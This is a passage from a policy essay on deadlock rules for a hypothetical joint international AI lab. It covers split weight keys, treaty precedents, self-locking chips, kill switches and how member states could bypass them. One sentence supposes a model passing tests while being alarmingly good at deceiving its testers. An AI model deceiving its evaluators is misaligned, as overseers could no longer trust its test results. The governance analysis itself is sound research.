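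The eager founders have the opposite opportunity, since they need only one more key share. They could buy it, steal it or wait for an election in one of the four countries. The US has much less power over the key than over the lab's decisions. Its 52% of the equity lets it block any motion, but it holds only one of the nine key shares, so six other founders could open the file without it.

The split key has a more basic weakness. Chips can't normally train a model without decrypting its weights, so whoever controls a data centre might be able to copy the weights while the lab is working. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". By day 60 the weights would have been in use for two months, giving a government that expected a break-up time to prepare.

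The shares would still work after the lab was dissolved. The treaty would no longer govern when holders may combine them, but opening the file would still take six shares. Lowering that number to five would require six members to open the file and encrypt it again. A founder that left would keep a working share, and the others couldn't verify a promise to destroy it. If three founders did destroy their shares, the remaining six would all have to agree to open the file, so each would have a veto.

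A treaty could require members to hand their shares to neutral custodians, or to destroy them by a fixed date. Destruction becomes more attractive with time, because an ageing checkpoint loses its value to the members but may still be dangerous if stolen.

### How real treaties end

The European Space Agency (ESA) has one of the shortest dissolution clauses. Under *Article XXV*, as reproduced on the website of the Japanese space agency, JAXA, ESA ends if it has fewer than five member states or if its members agree to end it. A liquidation authority then negotiates with the countries where ESA has its headquarters and other sites. The remaining members share any surplus in proportion to their past contributions, so a state that leaves shortly before dissolution gets none of it.

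Applied to the invented lab, that formula would entitle the US to more of the cluster than it hosts. If only the founders had invested, and in proportion to their equity, the US would have paid 78% of the cost. Its share of a cluster worth $5 billion would be $3.9 billion, but only $2.5 billion worth of chips would be on its soil, so the other eight would owe it $1.4 billion in cash or chips. ESA's liquidators can only negotiate with host countries, and a lab's liquidators might find it hard to collect what is owed.

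ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven partners, including the US, China and Russia. Under the ITER Agreement (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), France eventually takes over the reactor and the fund the project has built up to dismantle it. France must use the technology only for peaceful purposes and report on the dismantling to the members that contributed to the fund. ITER owns what its staff invent, but every member gets an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use those inventions for fusion research, even after the member withdraws or the agreement ends.

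So the host gets the hardware, and every member gets the knowledge. That makes sense for a fusion reactor, because its partners want to spread what they learn. For an AI lab, the same terms would mean giving every member a copy of the model weights.

The Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970, covers a technology closer to dangerous AI. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in it to enrich uranium together, and Khan took his designs from their joint project. The treaty's text, published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), contains two promises that resemble a lab's training ban. Article III forbids the partners to exploit the centrifuge process commercially outside the joint project. Article VI forbids them to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them.

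If a partner withdraws or the treaty ends, the duties on secrecy, weapons and inspections stay in force until the partners agree on replacements. A deadlock over replacements would therefore leave these duties in place. Article III isn't among them, so former partners could compete with each other, but they would still have to keep the technology secret and out of new weapons programmes.

The drafters of a lab treaty would have to decide which of the two articles their training ban resembles. The eager founders would presumably call the ban a promise not to compete, which should end with the partnership, while the objectors would call it a safety duty that should continue. If the ban outlasted the lab, somebody would still have to inspect data centres and approve exceptions, so part of the organisation would have to survive.

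Almelo also lets a partner pursue a project alone without ending the partnership. A partner that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint enterprise. If the enterprise doesn't accept within four months, the partner can go ahead alone, though it must also offer the enterprise the results and wait up to another four months before using them. A similar rule in an AI lab would let the founders who want the run take it elsewhere after four months. The objectors could use that time for testing, but they would lose their veto.

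None of these treaties ends because its members are deadlocked. Terminating Almelo or ITER requires every member's consent, and ESA dissolves only if its members agree to it or many of them leave. A lab that dissolved whenever a vote failed would be much more fragile than any of the three.

### Dissolution as a threat

Fragility could be useful if it frightened members into settling. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a similar device in contract law, which they called a penalty default. If an American sales contract omits the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one, but if it omits the quantity, the court generally won't enforce the contract. Hardly anyone wants that, so the parties have a good reason to write the quantity down.

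The economist Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, questioned whether penalty defaults have any theoretical justification. Ayres read Maskin as claiming that they are inefficient and wrote a reply defending them.

The contract version applies to people who are still drafting and can avoid the penalty by adding a line. An equivalent rule for a joint lab would end it at the first deadlock if the treaty didn't provide for deadlocks, which would give negotiators a strong reason to fill that gap in Forethought's draft. A default that dissolves the lab on day 60 is much harsher, because members can avoid it only by settling the question that already divides them.

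The members might also expect to avoid dissolution. At the deadline, most governments would probably prefer another month of talks to the end of the lab. In the earlier bargaining example, the cautious member A and the eager member B split the value of a deal 60/40 when the default is a freeze and 40/60 when it is dissolution. Suppose both see an 80% chance of a long extension with the chips off and a 20% chance that the lab will end. A's no-deal payoff is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27, and B's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 15. They split the deal 56/44, close to the 60/40 split under a freeze.

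As with a notice period, the drafters would have to decide in advance whether the run continues during an extension. Otherwise the lab could dissolve because its members disagreed about this, even though they had all wanted the extension.

The treaty could make the threat more believable by forbidding extensions or requiring all nine founders to approve them, but then more labs would end by accident. If each deadlock carried the same 20% risk of failure as free bargaining in the Aberdeen experiment, a lab would have a 51% chance of surviving three deadlocks.

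The threat of dissolution is weakest against a member that would do well alone. If B's exit payoff were 90 instead of 35, A and B would get 105 in total from a break-up and only 100 from a deal. B could then vote no until the deadline passed. Any member that hosts a large share of the chips might be in this position. The ITER Agreement bars the host from withdrawing, whereas a dissolve default would let a host leave just by voting no.

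The US would lose something in a break-up, though. Forethought suggests that countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment could threaten to stop selling to the US, or to sell to China instead. Such threats would make a break-up less attractive to Washington. But losing these supplies would take time to hurt the US, because the chips already there would keep working.

Deleting the weights can also make the penalty more even. If deletion cut B's payoff from 35 to 20 and left A's at 15, the split after a deal would move from 40/60 to 47.5/52.5. A training ban that survived the lab would presumably cut B's payoff further. Dissolution is therefore most effective as a threat when it leaves nobody with a usable model or permission to train another, but an eager founder would be least willing to sign that version.

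The threat of dissolution probably weakens as the models improve, because a member that expects to build AGI alone needs partners less. Forethought wants a joint project's rules to be temporary, partly because members could design better ones later with AGI's help. But if the rules lapsed when members couldn't agree on new ones, the lab might break up just when one member had the most to gain from it.

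### What members would hold back

Governments that expect a break-up will prepare for it. Suppose a member can put $100 million into a large shared site abroad or into chips at home that it lends to the lab. The shared site is more efficient and would return $150 million if the lab survives, but only $20 million if it dissolves. The chips at home would return $130 million if the lab survives and $80 million if it dissolves. If the chance of dissolution is above 25%, the member does better on average by keeping its chips at home.

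The same reasoning would lead a member to keep its best researchers in a national programme. Each precaution leaves the member better off outside the lab, which weakens the threat of dissolution and makes a break-up more likely. A rule meant to hold the members together could gradually make them less dependent on one another.

Existing treaties limit this by making it harder to leave. The partners in the Treaty of Almelo couldn't give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years. ITER has a similar ten-year wait, and a member that then withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost.

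Who joins would depend heavily on what happens to the weights. An average founder other than the US would pay about 3% of the founders' costs, or $140 million for a $5 billion cluster. If every member received a copy when the lab dissolved, that founder would leave on day 60 with a checkpoint that took $288 million worth of chip time to produce. That would attract small countries and might make some of them welcome a deadlock, but the US would be paying most of the costs for eight possible competitors. If the US kept the weights instead, its allies would have good reason to stay out.

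A cautious government might join because the dissolve rule would guarantee that it never had to stay in a project it thought was reckless. But it would still be exposed to whatever the others built after the break-up.

### The krill limit that lapsed

An Antarctic fishing rule shows what can happen when members let a shared restriction expire. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members decide by consensus, limits the krill catch in the south-west Atlantic to 620,000 tonnes a season. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. From 2009, Conservation Measure 51-07 also spread the catch out, allowing boats to take no more than 25% of the total, or 155,000 tonnes, from the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula.

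The second rule had an expiry date, and by 2024 members had been extending it a year at a time. That October they discussed a package that combined higher catch limits with a new protected area and better monitoring. China argued that the catch limits didn't need to be tied to the protected area, while most members thought it unsafe to adopt one part without the others (CCAMLR, 2024). When the package failed, the chair proposed another one-year extension. Most members supported it, but there was no consensus, so the rule lapsed. China called the expiry "a natural outcome of its text" and said it might not drastically affect fishing, because sea ice and the industry's voluntary closures would still restrict the boats.

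The effect on fishing was large and quick, according to CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026):

| Catch in tonnes | 2024 season | 2025 season |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| Total | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The total catch had been rising for years, so the lapse may explain little of that increase. The shift towards the peninsula is much stronger evidence of the lapse's effect. Catches there had stayed between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes in each of the previous twelve seasons, then more than doubled in the first season without the rule. Norwegian and Chinese boats took 92% of the catch there. The rule had existed to prevent this concentration of fishing, though these figures don't measure how much the wildlife suffered.

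The overall limit had no expiry date and stayed in force through the deadlock. The fishery closed early under it on 1 August 2025 and again on 12 August 2026, according to ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026). The head of Aker QRILL, a krill-fishing company, told WeAreAquaculture's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* that the latest closure showed the system was working. That is fair for the total catch, since the 2025 catch exceeded the limit by less than 1%, but it doesn't address where the boats fished. If a joint lab dissolved, a training ceiling that outlived the treaty could serve the same purpose as the overall krill limit. Without one, nothing would stop the former members from training as much as they could afford.

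The approaching expiry didn't work as a penalty default because it didn't threaten everyone equally. Most members feared it, and even the krill industry's association called it undesirable, but any member content to let the rule expire could block an extension. Earlier extensions may also have made the deadline look less serious than it was.

The lapse also didn't push members into a deal. In 2025 they rejected both a replacement rule and a Norwegian proposal to raise the overall limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes (Mongabay, *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules*, 2025). The next annual meeting ended on 30 October 2026, again without revised krill rules (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). Restoring the old restriction now requires consensus, which members couldn't reach when they tried to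 keep it.

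## Permissions that expire, and different defaults for different decisions

A default that goes against a host state works only if the host cooperates or the hardware makes refusal difficult. The founders' treaty could require the chips to stop on day 60, but half of them are in the United States, which wants the run to finish, and American technicians could leave them on. The other governments could protest, withhold money or try a kill switch in a building that American guards control.

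### Chips that lock themselves

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their use. A second processor attached to each AI chip checks the chip's work against a set of rules. A rule might stop the chip from training a model above a certain size until the model passes safety checks. The companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering.

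Each approving state signs the rules digitally with a secret key, and the factory stores a matching public key in every device. The device can use these public keys to check who signed a set of rules, but nobody can use them to forge a signature. The device accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each set also has an expiry date, perhaps three months ahead, which the device tracks with its own clock. If nothing new has arrived by then, the device locks. To keep one government from locking the devices by refusing to sign, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules.

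Suppose the invented lab uses such chips, and its nine founders all signed 90 days of permission when the run began. The deadlock on day 60 has no effect for the first month. On day 90, with a quarter of the run still to do, the outcome depends on how many signatures an extension needs:

| Rule for extending the permission | What happens on day 90 | Equivalent default |
|---|---|---|
| Any one founder can extend | The run goes on | Continue |
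| Any five can extend | The run goes on, because five want it to | Continue |
| Six must agree | The chips lock, one signature short | Freeze |
| All nine must agree | The chips lock | Freeze |
| Nobody can extend, but expired chips fall back to a baseline mode | The run stops, but small jobs and approved models still work | Partial freeze |

The extension threshold is therefore a default rule, even if the engineers who set it think of it as a technical detail.

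The baseline mode in the last row is a permanent minimum that no government can take away. Aarne and Petrie compared it to a bill of rights. It would allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and perhaps the use of models that the approvers had once accepted as safe. The four objectors would presumably want this mode, since it stops training but allows tests. Unfortunately, Aarne and Petrie expected it to be very hard to build into early versions. A lab could get a cruder version by giving some chips a longer permission than others. For example, 10,000 chips with a year's permission for testing would keep working when the rest locked.

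A permission can also run out after a set amount of computing. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences that contain both an expiry date and a computing budget, which a chip can check without a network connection. A budget suits a training run better than a date alone. A permission for 5 × 10^26 operations would end halfway through the hypothetical run, however many chips the host added to speed it up. If the cluster broke down for a week, the lab wouldn't use up any of its budget during that time.

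### How a member could get around the lock

A host that cuts its data centre off from the network could use the chips only until their current permission expires, because they would receive no new permission and their clocks would keep running. If the US seized its 50,000 chips on day 60, it could use them until day 90 and complete a quarter of the remaining work.

Shorter permissions leave the host less time, but they also create more occasions for a deadlock. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing, the trade-off looks like this:

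| Length of each permission | Renewals in a 120-day run | Chance that all succeed | Average time left to a host that seizes its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 90% | 45 days |
| 30 days | 3 | 73% | 15 days |
| 10 days | 11 | 31% | 5 days |

The lock also doesn't restrict chips outside the system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in circulation will stay in use for a long time. If the US had a copy of the checkpoint, it could finish the run on ordinary chips outside the lab, so the lock's effectiveness depends on how well the weights are protected.

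Aarne and Petrie warned about a worse case, in which a state could secretly find a way to bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign any updates. Everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept running. In the invented lab, a rule requiring all nine signatures would let any founder that found such a bypass do this. That founder could also refuse to sign a repair that would close the bypass.

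Letting a majority extend the old rules removes the threat of a general lockout but creates another way to cheat. Once all nine founders had signed stricter rules, five of them could secretly sign an extension of the old ones and load it onto chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. The chips could report which rules they were running, but a government could claim that some chips had gone missing. Aarne and Petrie suggested keeping each signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they left the details to future research.

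They also modelled whether a state would want to cheat. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning an AI race W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win, breaking it pays only when:

W × (1 − d) × p > 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, the cheat needs at least a 74% chance of winning. With W = 2, 56% is enough. Locked chips can raise this chance, p, because the other side needs time to free its own chips after it discovers the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore thought that an agreement in which states only verify each other's conduct would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips. If one side cheats on a verification-only agreement, the other can respond immediately. But in a joint lab, responding immediately means racing to finish the run that some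 members wanted to stop.

### What existed by 2026

Nobody could buy these chips in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and classed off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences as "requires R&D", meaning the designs are plausible but have no working prototypes. The design by Aarne and Petrie, which got the same rating, reached an early demonstration in November 2024, when funders also put about $4 million into the idea. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that there were no active projects and that progress seemed to have stalled. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also notes that enforcement in chips remains mostly at the stage of policy proposals. It proposes chips that can slow AI down by degrees, whereas most earlier designs can only switch it on or off.

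The extra circuitry would be small. One design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), spreads thousands of licence-checking blocks across the chip, and Ansari says 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The difficulty is how long it would take to introduce them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. If leading chip firms had started in December 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

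A joint lab could move faster, because it needs the feature only in its own 100,000 chips, but even on the optimistic estimate it would wait until mid-2028. A cheaper option is to adapt the counters that H100s already contain for measuring their own activity. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a determined adversary, because software can reach those counters. A host state would also have physical possession of the chips. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it. The other members would then learn if the US had broken the lock, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

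Politicians in Washington were meanwhile debating a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips to catch smugglers. Nvidia's representatives privately told a congressman that they could build this, while the industry's association called it "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, negotiators were considering the bill for the annual defence act, and the committee's version gave the government up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Location checks could help find chips that had gone missing from a joint lab, but they wouldn't stop a training run.

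### Switches that somebody has to use

Forethought's draft would give every founder's leadership access to kill switches. Under expiring permissions, the chips eventually stop if nobody signs a new permission, but with a kill switch they keep running unless somebody uses it. A switch therefore enforces a freeze only if some government is willing to be seen stopping a billion-dollar run, and it gives the other governments nothing to sign or refuse beforehand.

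The switches are also weakest against the danger they are meant for, a US seizure of the project. Any host can cut the power to its own buildings without a special device, so the switches are useful only when one founder wants to stop chips in another's territory. If the stop signal travels over a network, the host can block it. An expiring permission works better here, because the chips stop when no renewal message arrives.

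Industrial plants have long used emergency shutdown systems. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where such systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. This is quite different from a government using a switch because it lost a vote. If any of nine governments can use the switch alone, the lab in effect needs unanimity to keep running.

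An American bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow down or shut off models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, as James (2026) reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The maximum fine is about four times the daily cost of the invented lab's chips, so a contractor would probably obey. But the law would help only when Washington wanted to stop, which it doesn't on day 60. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use such switches, what they would shut off or when that would be justified.

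### Six decisions, six defaults

A lab can set different defaults for different kinds of decision. At least six kinds come up repeatedly, and they differ in what members lose by waiting.

The natural default for a new run is that it doesn't begin unless the members vote for it. They have not yet spent the money, and a government that dislikes the plan can bargain over its terms before anyone depends on it. The drawbacks are that chips may sit idle between runs and that each new run gives some member a chance to demand favours. The lab can reduce idle time by voting early. If members vote on the next run 60 days before the current one ends, a deadlock can last 60 days before any chips sit idle.

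It is harder to choose a default for finishing a training run. The run could continue as long as test results stay inside a range the members approved in advance, and pause if they fall outside it. But members can set a range only for abilities they thought of testing. A model might stay within the approved range for hacking and still be alarmingly good at deceiving its testers.

The default for deploying a finished model should probably be to wait, because the case for keeping options open by waiting is stronger at deployment than during training. But a lab that can't deploy the model earns nothing from it and must still guard it. An objector also has more bargaining power once the lab has paid for the whole training run.

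Patches to a model already in service should go ahead unless members vote to stop them, because customers are exposed to the flaw until it is fixed. But retraining can introduce new flaws or add abilities without a vote. The lab can test the model before and after each patch, and restore the old version if the new one scores higher on dangerous tasks.

Nobody can undo a mistaken release of model weights, so the default should be no release, and there is little reason to let the threshold for approving one fall after a delay. The best counterargument concerns power, since other countries depend on whoever runs the lab as long as the weights stay secret. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, keeping the lab's weights secret protects very little, though the world also loses very little by waiting.

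An emergency stop should last as long as the danger does. But if lifting it requires the votes of six of the nine founders, an official who raises a false alarm can freeze the lab for months. A stop that lapses automatically has the same weakness as the thirty-day limit in MIRI's treaty, since if members deadlocked, the chips would restart even if nothing had been explained. One compromise is to let the safety officer order a short stop, which becomes open-ended only if outside testers confirm the danger.

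Together, the defaults could look like this. "Double majority" means the lab's usual rule of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.

| Decision | Default outcome | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | No run | Double majority |
| Finish a run with results inside the approved range | The run goes on | Double majority |
| Finish a run with results outside the range | Pause for testing | Double majority at any time, or any five founders after 30 days |
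| Deploy a model | It stays inside the lab | Double majority |
| Patch a model in service | The patch goes ahead, within a monthly computing limit | Double majority |
| Release weights | No release | Double majority |
| Lift an emergency stop | Chips restart after 14 days, or stay off if testers confirm the danger | Double majority |

The third row contains the main compromise. Objectors get a one-month pause without having to win a vote, and then a bare majority of founders can resume training. Locking chips could enforce this if permission for the second half of the run required six signatures during the pause and five afterwards.

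### Defaults that change as models improve

The right default may also depend on how capable the models have become. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Suppose a serious accident has convinced governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but they do not know how dangerous. They could forbid all large computations at first, then allow particular kinds as evidence of safety came in. Users would know that the rules could not become stricter later. But a ratchet would be a poor choice for a lab that starts with fairly harmless models, because the members could not tighten the rules when the models became dangerous.

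Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* proposes the opposite sequence, in which development continues first and pauses later. The US would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention once AI starts to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when that point had arrived, guided by benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from things like stealing weights. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

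A fixed month is short enough for the US to promise, and it comes when the evidence is clearer and governments can get advice from better AI. The month alone can do little for safety research, but the convention could agree on a longer pause.

The plan has no explicit rule for what happens if the delegates can't agree. Since the promise covers only a month, development would presumably resume on day 31, so the default is a brief freeze, after which work continues. A government that wanted to resume would only have to prolong the talks until the month ended. The US would probably still have the final word, as Forethought concedes.

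The pause also uses up a month of the lead. By the lead arithmetic, with another month lost to theft and leaks, the US would need a lead of more than two months if its rivals worked at its own normal pace, and more than three if they worked twice as fast. Forethought accepts that the plan could fail if the lead is only a few months, and that delegates might arrive too late if progress is very fast. It suggests agreeing beforehand that the pause starts as soon as the panel declares that the threshold has been reached. A commenter on the proposal's Effective Altruism Forum post worried that the panel might declare this when no intelligence explosion was under way, or that everyone would wait for one that never came.

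A joint lab could use the same trigger to change its own defaults. Until the panel made its declaration, a run with normal results would continue. Afterwards, every run would need a new vote after a month's pause. The eager founders might find this easier to agree to because they would be giving up a future advantage without knowing exactly when it would matter.

### Day 60 with mixed defaults

Suppose the members of the invented lab had adopted the schedule in the table and approved a range for hacking test results, and the checkpoint's results exceed that range. The run pauses on day 60. The lab uses 10% of the chips for tests and 60% to serve customers at the normal price, so the 30-day pause costs about $43 million.

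In the first version, the members honestly disagree about the test result. The testers might discover that the training data contained many solutions to the same kind of hacking exercise, so the score overstated what the model could do to a real network. One objector would probably change its vote, and the run would resume early. If the testers found no evidence either way, the five eager founders could restart the run on day 90 and finish it on day 150. The objectors would have had a month of testing and could still block deployment. If the testers found something alarming, the safety officer could order an emergency stop, which only a vote of six founders could lift. The schedule works quite well in this version, but it depends heavily on the testers' judgement and independence.

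In the second version, one of the four objectors doesn't care about the result and wants more chips on its territory. Under an open-ended freeze, it could hold out while the losses mounted. Under this time-limited pause, its vote can save the others at most $43 million on the first day, and about $1.4 million less each day after that. By day 90 its vote is worth nothing, because five founders can proceed without it.

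But the same government can wait until the model is finished and then refuse to approve deployment, where no time limit applies. If the model could earn $2 billion, the government has much more bargaining power then than it had on day 60. The schedule has only postponed the point at which a government can use its veto to extract concessions. Letting a bare majority of founders deploy after a delay would prevent this, but it would also remove the protection that persuaded the sincere objectors to accept the restart.

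In the third version, a rival is two months behind and working at the lab's normal pace. If it also gains a month through theft and leaks, it will have caught up by the end of a 30-day pause. The pause still has an advantage over a freeze that ends only when a rival comes close. The eager founders know from the start that the pause will end, so they don't need the other members to accept their estimate of the rival's progress. News of the rival may also persuade the sixth founder to end the pause early.

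Here too, the pressure then moves to deployment. Suppose the rival starts selling a model with the same hacking skill while the lab's finished model is locked away. The members' security agencies would want to use the lab's model to find holes in their own power grids before attackers did. The objectors might agree to that and still oppose opening the model to customers, but the schedule has only one row for both uses.

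### Arguments about which rule applies

The power-grid case shows how quickly members would start arguing about categories, which matter more when different decisions have different defaults. If deployment means any use outside the research team, the security agencies would have to wait for a vote, but if it means sale to the public, the lab could give the model to every ministry in nine countries without a vote. Training the finished model for ten extra days could count as finishing the old run or starting a new one.

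Measurable boundaries help, so the treaty could define a run by its computing budget and deployment by who can send requests to the model. It could also set separate rules for the members' own defensive use. For anything the categories don't cover, the stricter of the two defaults could apply for a fixed period, such as ten days, while a named official decides. This gives the objectors a small advantage, which seems acceptable if the period really is short.

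Members could also deliberately relabel work to get the rule they prefer. Suppose each patch may use up to 10^22 operations without a vote. The invented cluster does that much computing in 100 seconds, so it could run 864 "patches" a day, one after another, and complete a frontier training run under the patching rule. The schedule therefore needs a monthly limit as well. A limit of 10^23 operations would allow ten patches of the maximum size and occupy the whole cluster for only 17 minutes a month. Objectors can relabel too. If an emergency stop is harder to end than an ordinary pause, they have a reason to describe every worrying result as an emergency, and to lobby for a safety officer who agrees.

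During the 30-day pause, the eager founders gain from delay because they can restart the run when the pause ends. They could dispute the choice of tests or delay the testers' security clearances. The treaty could count only the days on which the testers had full access to the checkpoint, but the objectors could then prolong the pause by claiming that access was incomplete. An official outside both camps would have to decide which days count.

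Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions when nobody is stalling. In the US, drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, normally ten months, or six for priority drugs. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had far more safety problems. The FDA replied that its own data differed and that it didn't approve drugs before it was ready, and it pointed out errors in the study. Carpenter admitted some of them, said that the agency's records had errors too, and recalculated. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

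| Share of drugs with a withdrawal or the most severe kind of warning | Approved just before a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

After the correction, the rate was still three times as high, but the comparison is based on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so an application that takes the full ten months may be a harder case to begin with.

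*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with more years of data and tried to compare similar drugs. It again found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that those drugs had more problems afterwards. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the problems may have arisen because the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks, suffered when time was short. The paper also noted that the deadlines might do more good than harm overall, because patients get useful drugs sooner. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News.

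Governments renewing a permission for AI chips would be under greater pressure than the FDA. When the agency missed a deadline, it risked its funding and its reputation for promptness, but no factory shut down. If the founders miss a renewal, 100,000 chips lock, which costs up to $4.8 million a day. On day 89 they would be tempted to sign first and work out the safety conditions later. The lab could require its testers to report 30 days before a permission expires, so that the last month is only for negotiation. It could also reduce the cost of missing the date by giving the chips other work while the members finish reading the report.
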